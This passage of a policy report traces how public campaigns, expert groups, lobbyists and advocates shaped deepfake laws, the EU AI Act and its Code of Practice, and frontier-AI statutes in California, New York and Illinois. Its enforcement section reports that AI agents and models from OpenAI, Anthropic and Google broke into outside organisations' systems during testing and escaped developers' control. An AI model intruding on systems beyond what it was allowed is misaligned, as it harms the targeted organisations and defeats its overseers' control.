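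A council's refusal counts here as a policy outcome, while a company's withdrawal is a change of conduct that needs no rule. Some opponents have tried to turn such wins into general laws. Ground News' *Study* (2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 300 data-centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026, that New York's lawmakers approved a moratorium on large projects, and that 70% of Americans polled by Gallup opposed data-centre construction in their area. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium on centres that need 20 megawatts or more. Both bills then needed a governor's signature.

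None of these wins changes how any company trains or tests a model. Residents got what they asked for, and people worried about superintelligence got some delay as a side effect, unless the projects moved elsewhere. The two campaigns share some supporters. Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both oppose new data centres, but most residents at a zoning hearing are there because of concerns about their own neighbourhood.

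### Why narrow harms got statutes

Victims of sexual deepfakes won binding laws on two continents within about three years, while people alarmed about AI in general won summits, promises and bills. An obvious explanation is that legislators can picture a victim like Elliston Berry more easily than a future catastrophe. Some European legislators could also picture themselves as victims. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and linked 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, to deepfake pornography. Eight women actually appeared in manipulated sexual images. The audit came out in October 2026, too late to have influenced the ban, but Lena Schilling, one of the Green MEPs who pressed for enforcement, had already been a target.

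The cases also differ in ways other than sympathy, though, so its effect is hard to isolate. The deepfake laws cost respectable companies little. Large platforms had endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and the EU ban still allows companies to sell image generators with adequate safeguards. A pause on frontier training would cost the richest companies in the industry a great deal. Legislators could also base the deepfake laws on existing offences, such as those against sharing intimate pictures, whereas nobody has yet enforced a legal definition of superintelligence. Hardly anyone disputes that deepfakes cause real harm, while researchers still disagree about the risk of extinction from AI.

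The data-centre cases offer limited evidence that identifiable victims can beat a rich opponent when the decision is local. Residents won some of their fights against large companies with a lot to lose. They had concrete grievances, and councillors recognised their names and needed their votes. At the federal level, Sanders tied data centres to fears about AI in general, and his moratorium bill went to a committee.

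Narrow laws have problems too. In July 2026, xAI sued to have Minnesota's ban on nudification technology struck down as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), a technology writer with no sympathy for xAI, thinks the company has a good case because the law is written far too broadly. Legislators can pass a badly drafted bill because its cause is popular, but the drafting then matters in court.

### Setting the agenda for other routes

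Defenders of public campaigning reply that it is unfair to expect letters and scandals to produce rules on their own. They argue that public debate determines which subjects officials must deal with, and that lobbyists, advisers and litigants then shape the resulting policy. On this view, the 2023 letters succeeded because they made extreme risk a respectable subject for ministers, regardless of what happened to the proposed pause.

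The reply is right about the nudification ban. Within ten weeks of the scandal, governments that had treated new prohibitions as unacceptable were threatening to block a whole package unless it included one. France and Spain pushed for the ban inside the Council, but the public outcry had prompted them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also fits, since Cruz was the insider and the family's story was the reason for his bill.

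The claim that the 2023 letters set the agenda is much harder to check, because almost anything governments did about AI after May 2023 could count as evidence for it. One test is whether officials took up subjects they had earlier set aside, as the EU's legislators did with nudification. The White House and Brussels were already working on AI policy when the letters appeared, and governments did not act on the letters' distinctive request, a halt to training. The letters probably did shift some official attention towards catastrophic risk, as von der Leyen's speech suggests, but that is a change in what officials talked about rather than in policy.

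The stages below are those the cases had reached by early December 2026.

| Case | Furthest stage reached | Strength of attribution to public discourse |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Proposed, as one of the sources cited in a 2026 bill | Strong for the citation, weak for anything governments adopted |
| 2023 extinction statement | No rule requested | Moderate for officials' attention only |
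| TAKE IT DOWN Act | In force, with FTC warnings sent | Strong for the bill's origin, shared with the White House for its passage |
| EU nudification ban | In force, with requests for information sent | Strong for the timing, moderate for the wording |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | Strong for the bill's timing, with no adopted rule to explain |
| Data-centre opposition | Conduct changed at some sites, with moratoriums through two legislatures | Strong at single sites, weak for the national totals |

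## Insider roles: who shaped the EU AI Act

Public outcry persuaded EU governments to ban nudification systems in 2026, but they did it by adding a clause to the AI Act, which insiders had been shaping for years. The European Commission appointed experts to advise it on AI in 2018 and proposed the Act in April 2021. The Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024. Companies and campaigners asked for changes throughout, and enough drafts, position papers and meeting records are now public to compare many of their requests with the law.

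People who take insider roles expect their access to the drafters to lead to changes in the Act's text. Four things have to be true for this to work.

1. The insider reaches the drafters while they can still change the wording.
2. The insider asks for something the drafters would not have written anyway.
3. The drafters put it in.
4. It survives the later stages, including the closed three-way talks.

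A record of a meeting supports only the first of these.

Three kinds of insiders worked on the AI Act. Appointed experts are chosen by officials to advise them or draft a document, and normally serve in a personal capacity. Company lobbyists speak for firms or industries that the rules may bind. Civil society advisers work for non-profits, such as digital rights groups, and supply amendments and arguments that legislators' small staffs have no time to prepare.

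### The High-Level Expert Group

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked them for ethical guidelines and policy advice. Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch each had an employee in the group. So did the consumer organisation BEUC and the digital rights group Access Now, and many of the other members were academics. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* describes the group as "dominated by industry representatives". Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, complained that only four of the 52 were ethicists.

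The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, with seven requirements that AI systems should meet. Two years later the Commission proposed binding rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. In the accompanying memorandum, it wrote that these rules were "derived from the Ethics Guidelines of the HLEG". The final law keeps most of the proposed rules.

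| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Where it went in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Binding duty to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them |
| Technical robustness and safety | Binding duties on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and risk management |
| Privacy and data governance | Binding duties on the quality of data, with privacy mostly left to existing law |
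| Transparency | Binding duty to give users of the system adequate information |
| Accountability | Binding duties to keep documents and logs and run a quality management system |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Partly binding, as a duty to examine data for bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly left to voluntary codes of conduct |

Officials rarely admit where a law's wording came from, and this admission makes the case the best-documented example of expert influence on the Act. The admission is not quite conclusive, because the Commission was proposing a contested law and had reason to show that experts supported it. The experts also weren't the only source. EU product safety law supplied the procedures for assessment before sale, and a German government commission had proposed sorting AI systems into five levels of risk in October 2019. The group didn't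 cause the Commission to legislate, either. Ursula von der Leyen promised an AI law in July 2019, as a candidate for the Commission presidency.

The group's best-known dispute was over prohibitions. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, spent months drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Just after the guidelines came out, Metzinger wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the group's chair, a former president of Nokia, had asked whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed, and that many industry members had objected to any red lines. The published guidelines list "critical concerns" and prohibit nothing. Metzinger called the exercise ethics washing. He was on the losing side, but his account is more credible because he also judged the guidelines the best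 of their kind in the world.

The defeat mattered less than it seemed to in 2019, because the industry members who could soften the group's guidelines did not write the law. That June, the same group recommended in a second report a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale. The Commission's 2021 proposal prohibited social scoring by public authorities, and the final law extended the ban to companies. The Act does not cover military uses, so autonomous weapons fell outside it.

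Companies may have had more success on the question of who checks that a high-risk system complies. The Commission's white paper of February 2020 envisaged compulsory checks before sale and a role for independent testing centres, but its 2021 proposal let most providers assess their own systems. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that large technology companies had lobbied for self-assessment. The Commission gave a different reason, that professional certifiers had too little experience with AI. Both explanations fit the dates, and no published document shows which is right.

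### General-purpose AI enters the law

The 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended use. This left no obvious place for general-purpose AI models, the Act's later term for models that can do many different tasks and go into many products. From 2021, the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, was among the groups that asked legislators to cover such systems.

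Governments changed their position on general-purpose AI more than once. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed that supplying a general-purpose system should not by itself bring anyone under the law. France took the chair in January 2022 and by May had proposed that general-purpose systems should meet the high-risk requirements if they might be put to a high-risk use, which gave companies a definite text to oppose.

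OpenAI was one of the companies that lobbied on the EU AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in June 2022 and expressed concern that the law would treat more and more systems as high-risk by default. In September the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. Its requests can be compared with the law that the EU adopted in 2024.

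| What OpenAI asked for in September 2022 | What the 2024 Act provides |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | No such default. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and a company that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the high-risk duties |
| Scrap an amendment making systems high-risk if their text or images could pass as human work | The amendment is absent. Providers must mark generated content so that machines can detect it |
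| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks escape the high-risk rules, unless they profile people |
| Let providers update systems quickly for safety reasons without a long assessment | No general exemption. Changes that the provider planned at the first assessment need no new one, as in the 2021 proposal |

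Measured by preference attainment, OpenAI did very well. After the Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, Sarah Chander of the campaign network European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." The final law was much the same on the first three requests.

The dates weaken the case for influence. Three months after receiving the white paper, the Council adopted a position that still applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, which OpenAI had objected to in principle. The Council did soften the requirements, by leaving the details to a later Commission act and by exempting providers who ruled out every high-risk use in their instructions. The exemption for minor tasks also began before the white paper. In July 2022, two months earlier, the Czech government, then chairing the Council, circulated a draft that exempted systems whose output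 was "purely accessory" to a human decision. OpenAI can't have suggested that wording in September, though it or another company might have raised the idea in private before then.

Without OpenAI's lobbying, the outcome would probably have been much the same, because Microsoft and Google had also been asking for duties to fall on whoever uses a model for a risky purpose. It is harder to rule out that the three companies together made a difference. The Parliament had its own reason to create a separate category for general-purpose models, because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had made it obvious that they differed from tools built for one purpose, such as hiring. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the new category.

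### France, Germany and Italy in late 2023

The Parliament's position of June 2023 would have required every provider of a "foundation model" to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. Stanford researchers had coined the term two years earlier for large models that serve as a base for other products. During the three-way talks in autumn 2023, negotiators moved towards a tiered scheme, with the heaviest duties for the most powerful models.

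In November France, Germany and Italy came out against it. In a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first. The three countries had about 47% of the EU's population, but EU rules require at least four governments to block a law, so they needed one more. With European elections due the following June, a long delay might have killed the Act.

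Many people in Brussels believed that two AI companies, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had influenced the French and German position on the Act. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and held shares in it, which gave the company something close to an insider in government. He said that he had respected the French ethics rules for former ministers. Mistral's chief executive argued publicly that the EU should regulate uses of AI rather than models. Paris and Berlin might have taken the same position without lobbying, since both governments wanted a European rival to the American laboratories.

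The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a level that very few models had reached in 2023. Providers who publish a model's weights and architecture under an open licence are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless the model has systemic risk.

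Who won depends on what the final deal is compared with. Model makers lost compared with having no law, because they would then have had no such duties. Smaller developers such as Mistral gained a good deal compared with the Parliament's June text, because the duty to reduce risks now applied only above a threshold that their models did not yet reach. The three governments failed to keep the rules voluntary, but the code of practice they preferred survived in part, as the main way to show compliance until technical standards existed. President Emmanuel Macron complained about the deal within days, which suggests that France had wanted more.

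### What counts of meetings can show

During these negotiations, Corporate Europe Observatory published the meeting counts introduced earlier, in which most of the meetings that MEPs and senior Commission officials held on the Act were with corporate interests. The group also obtained a document containing 134 pages of changes that Meta proposed to EU governments.

These figures are good evidence that companies had more access than anyone else. They leave out some meetings, because the disclosure rules of the time covered senior Commission officials but not the staff who drafted the text, and national governments had no common register of their meetings with companies. They also group together companies with different interests. A small firm that builds software on another company's model benefits when the model's maker carries more of the legal burden, but its meetings count as corporate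 just as Google's do. Corporate interests may also have had 66% of MEPs' meetings because they made 66% of the requests.

The Observatory is itself a campaigner and published the figures to push for stricter rules. That is a reason to check its conclusions, though not to doubt its arithmetic. In the same release, it warned that major governments, under pressure from companies, were pushing to leave the most advanced models unregulated. Negotiators agreed to regulate those models a few weeks later, despite the lopsided access. Campaigners can reasonably reply that their warnings helped bring this about.

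Civil society groups had far fewer meetings but still got some of what they asked for. In November 2021 more than a hundred of them, led by European Digital Rights, jointly demanded that organisations be required to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it, among other things. The Commission's proposal contained no such duty. The Parliament added one in June 2023, and the final Act keeps it for public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The coalition also wanted people to have the right to complain to an authority and to get an explanation of decisions made with AI, and the Act includes a version of each.

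That sequence is better evidence of influence than any count of meetings, and it suggests that the groups' influence was in the Parliament. They lost more often in the Council, where governments wanted leeway for their police. The coalition had asked for a complete ban on remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places, but police may still use it to look for missing people, some suspects in serious crimes and imminent threats.

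### Writing the Code of Practice

The Act states the duties of model makers in a few broad paragraphs. The Code of Practice, which the Commission's AI Office organised between September 2024 and July 2025, turns these duties into detailed measures, with one chapter each on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (World Internet Conference, 2025). They included Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on reducing risks, and Marietje Schaake, a former MEP, who led the one on companies' internal governance. More than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, non-profits and governments could comment on the drafts. The thirteen had a stronger insider role than the 2018 expert group because they drafted the code itself.

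The text changed considerably between the first draft, in November 2024, and the last.

- The second draft, that December, included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that makers of the most powerful models had to assess. In the third, of March 2025, it became one that they could choose to consider. Only four risks remained compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI.
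- The final version kept those four and also required companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.
- The chairs cut the number of commitments from 18 in the third draft to 12.

Several MEPs who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead members on it, protested to the Commission about the third draft. They said nobody had meant those risks to be optional. Their protest may have led to the partial restoration in July. Google and Meta had attacked the earlier drafts as unworkable, and their complaints may equally have led to the cuts.

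Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that the process had favoured the companies. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants mostly had to submit written comments and type questions into an online tool during large video meetings. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders had already walked out in December 2024. When the final text appeared, organisations representing authors, performers and publishers rejected its copyright chapter as too weak.

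The Commission answered that the process was open to all and that everyone could comment on every draft. The Act also supported its position, since it allows the AI Office to invite model providers and national authorities to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Some of the unequal treatment that the critics described therefore came from the Act itself, which is a better defence of the Commission's officials than of the arrangement.

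Companies also had structural power that did not depend on workshops. Signing was voluntary, and the code would have been of little use if no large developer signed it, so the chairs had to write something companies would accept.

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU code of practice, Euronews reported in August 2025. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach", according to TechInformed, which also noted that no Chinese company was on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply, according to the European Commission's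 *General FAQ*.

Meta's refusal to sign is some evidence against the idea that companies dictated the Code. Google signed but complained that the Code might slow AI in Europe, which is weaker evidence because a company that is content with a text may still complain in the hope of a milder one next time. It's also unclear how much the signatories had to change, because several had published their own safety policies before the Code existed.

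### What the Commission has enforced

The duties of model makers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not delay these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began.

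The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and had found the office very cooperative until then. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the office required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

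Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that not every provider had received a request, because the office already had a close dialogue with some. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went mainly to firms outside that informal exchange, while the Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. Regular access may therefore have spared some companies a formal request, at least at first. Officials may also simply have had the answers already.

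That summer OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By mid-September Google had disclosed a similar incident, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

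Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this puts the incidents out of the Commission's reach. But the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although legislators had in mind planned trials rather than escapes. A provider could argue that the duty to assess and reduce risks begins only once it has put the model on the market, and a few words chosen in 2023 may decide the first large case under the Act.

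By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to test them, Cornelißen reports. The next day, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. By 6 December, the Commission had not fined any model provider or opened a formal investigation of one under these rules.

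A Scientific Panel of 60 appointed experts also has a formal role at this stage. It advises the AI Office and can send it an official alert about a dangerous model, which the office can follow up with its legal powers. The European Commission convened the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The panel's published list of members includes Bengio and three others who led or helped to lead the drafting of the Code, and Raja Chatila and Fredrik Heintz from the 2018 expert group. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, came from The Future Society, a non-profit that had campaigned for strict rules on general-purpose models. People who campaign for a rule can thus end up advising on its enforcement, which is either a conflict of interest or the ordinary result of a field with few specialists.

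Companies are represented in a separate and much larger body, the Advisory Forum, whose 174 members come from industry, universities and civil society, according to Agence Europe. In November its members elected one co-chair from a digital rights group and one from a Portuguese AI company (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Future of Life Institute).

### How far each kind of insider got

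The stages below are those reached by 6 December 2026.

| Kind of insider | Outcome | Furthest stage reached | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed expert | High-risk requirements from the 2019 guidelines | Adopted, with application postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Strong for the content, weak for the decision to legislate |
| Appointed expert | Code of Practice | In use, with requests for information on the duties behind it | Strong for the wording, though companies' consent limited it |
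| Company lobbyist | Exemption for minor tasks | Adopted, with application postponed | Moderate for the industry, weak for OpenAI alone |
| Company lobbyist | Lighter duties for smaller model makers | In force | Moderate, shared with three governments that had their own motives |
| Civil society adviser | Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Adopted, with application postponed | Moderate to strong, through the Parliament |
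| Civil society adviser | Coverage of general-purpose models | In force, with requests for information sent | Weak to moderate, because ChatGPT would probably have forced the issue |

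## Expert advice and state law in California, New York and Illinois

The EU passed a single AI Act, so nobody can compare it with a version written without its expert group. American states come closer to allowing that comparison. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed four related bills on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's governor vetoed the first, and governors signed the other three. Only California's governor asked a group of experts for advice between bills.

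The expert advice mattered only if the experts proposed something the bills' authors would not have passed anyway, legislators kept it despite the lobbying, and it made the governor more willing to sign. Advocacy groups have a competing claim to the credit. In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which means it takes the idea to a legislator, helps draft the bill and campaigns for it. Two groups sponsored both California bills.

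### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister organisation of the non-profit that published the 2023 extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth-led group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The computing threshold was ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes the duties the bill would have imposed. Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could be fully shut down, and take reasonable measures to prevent "critical harm",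 such as a mass-casualty attack. Before release, the developer would have had to test for such harm and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Independent auditors would have checked compliance. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and adjusted which models the law covered. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model.

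If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or threatened public safety, a developer could have owed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, those limits would have been $50 million and $150 million.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Elon Musk also supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, described "staunch resistance" from much of Silicon Valley. Eight members of Congress from California also intervened against it, though federal politicians rarely intervene in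 state bills.

Both chambers passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act alone.

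The governor's veto message does not mention the companies' lobbying, so we can't tell from it how much the lobbying influenced him. The state's chamber of commerce thanked him and called the bill a threat to innovation (CalChamber, 2024). Economic Security California Action complained that he had ignored "overwhelming public support", and the same day the bill's three sponsors committed to further AI safety legislation.

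### What the experts changed

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics and policy leaders to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former California Supreme Court justice. Li had publicly opposed the bill that August, so the panel was not made up only of its supporters.

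The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. The group took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers, who know most about their own models, disclose how they manage risks and outsiders check those disclosures.

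Wiener had already introduced a second bill, SB 53, which at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. His office said in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the new duties drew on the experts' advice. The table compares his two bills with what the experts advised.

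| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Experts' advice, June 2025 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Don't rely on computing power alone, avoid general company-size thresholds, and make thresholds easy to change | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
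| Safety plan | Required, with a duty to take reasonable measures against critical harm | Disclose risks, safety practices and test results | Large developers publish a plan of their own design and must follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable, and a full shutdown capability | No specific advice | No equivalent |
| Outside checks | Independent audits | Third-party assessment, with legal protection for outside researchers | Developers describe how they use third parties, if at all |
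| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, with a narrow definition at first | Report within 15 days, and the public may report too |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Consider covering contractors, and risks that break no law | Only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Oversight body | New state board | Use existing authorities where possible | No new board |
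| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for a repeat | No figure | $1 million per violation |

The experts' main contribution was to shift the law from holding developers responsible for whether their models were safe, as SB 1047 would have done, to requiring them to disclose their safety practices and follow them, as SB 53 does. SB 53 mostly covers subjects that were already in SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues noted that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills with published safety plans and annual audits, so the idea of a disclosure-based law was circulating before the experts endorsed it.

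Still, there is good evidence that their advice affected SB 53. The dates fit, and the Assembly committee's staff matched each main part of the bill to a passage in the report. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom praised California's part in shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", and the experts had written of a blueprint for "well-balanced policies beyond its borders". The similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it shows only that someone in the governor's office had read the report.

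Wiener also had a tactical reason to cite the experts often, because a governor who had asked for their advice would find it awkward to veto a bill based on it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener. On that view, the experts made it easier for him to pass a bill he already wanted.

### What the opponents changed

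Legislators then cut the bill. The Assembly committee's staff wrote in September 2025 that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", which is an unusually direct statement of cause from the people handling the text. Legislators:

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
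- took whistleblower protection away from contractors;
- limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm;
- let developers send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state in confidence, instead of publishing them.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. The experts had recommended third-party assessment as strongly as disclosure, but SB 53 followed their advice on disclosure more closely.

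Opponents won only some of the changes they wanted. In a joint letter, the state chamber of commerce and two technology trade groups asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any fine, and legislators refused. In the same letter, they also used the experts' report to argue against the bill, noting that the experts had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. OpenAI had urged Newsom in August to treat companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice as complying with California's rules. SB 53 lets the state accept equivalent federal rules, but not the Code.

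Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Labour unions, safety groups and Anthropic supported it, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The Senate gave final approval by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

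Governor Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is hard to reconcile with his stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He had complained that SB 1047 judged models by their size and cost, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so a small company with a dangerous model faces even fewer duties. The real obstacles in 2024 were probably SB 1047's duty to prevent harm, its audits and its heavy fines, all of which SB 53 omits. New evidence might also have changed his mind. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction, and the experts cited this in their final report.

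### New York and Illinois

New York's legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, a few days before the California experts finished their report. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it without the backing of a governor's panel. Their version required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

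Investors and technology companies fought the Act. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Bores, then running for Congress, as its first target. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after legislators agreed to amend it, and they passed the amendments in March 2026. She described the amended Act as building on California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it but also asked for a federal law.

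New York's amended Act uses California's thresholds, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says New York sets a threshold of $100 million in computing costs and defines a catastrophe by 100 deaths or injuries, but those figures match the bill as legislators first passed it. The amended Act kept the 72-hour deadline.

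Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

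| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Model threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
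| Published safety plan and model reports | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In all three states, developers must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

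This comparison suggests that expert advice was not necessary. California's legislature passed SB 1047, New York's passed a fairly strict RAISE Act, and Illinois enacted the strictest surviving law, all without an expert panel. In California and New York, the governor was the main obstacle to a strong bill. The experts' contribution seems to have been helping to find a version that Newsom would sign, which Hochul then used as her model.

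That also means the three laws are not independent cases. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, credits California's law with inspiring the other two. Cuéllar and Scott Singer have an interest in that claim, since they worked on both this report and the one for Newsom. But law firms with no such interest also say the other two laws borrowed from California's.

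### The first year of SB 53

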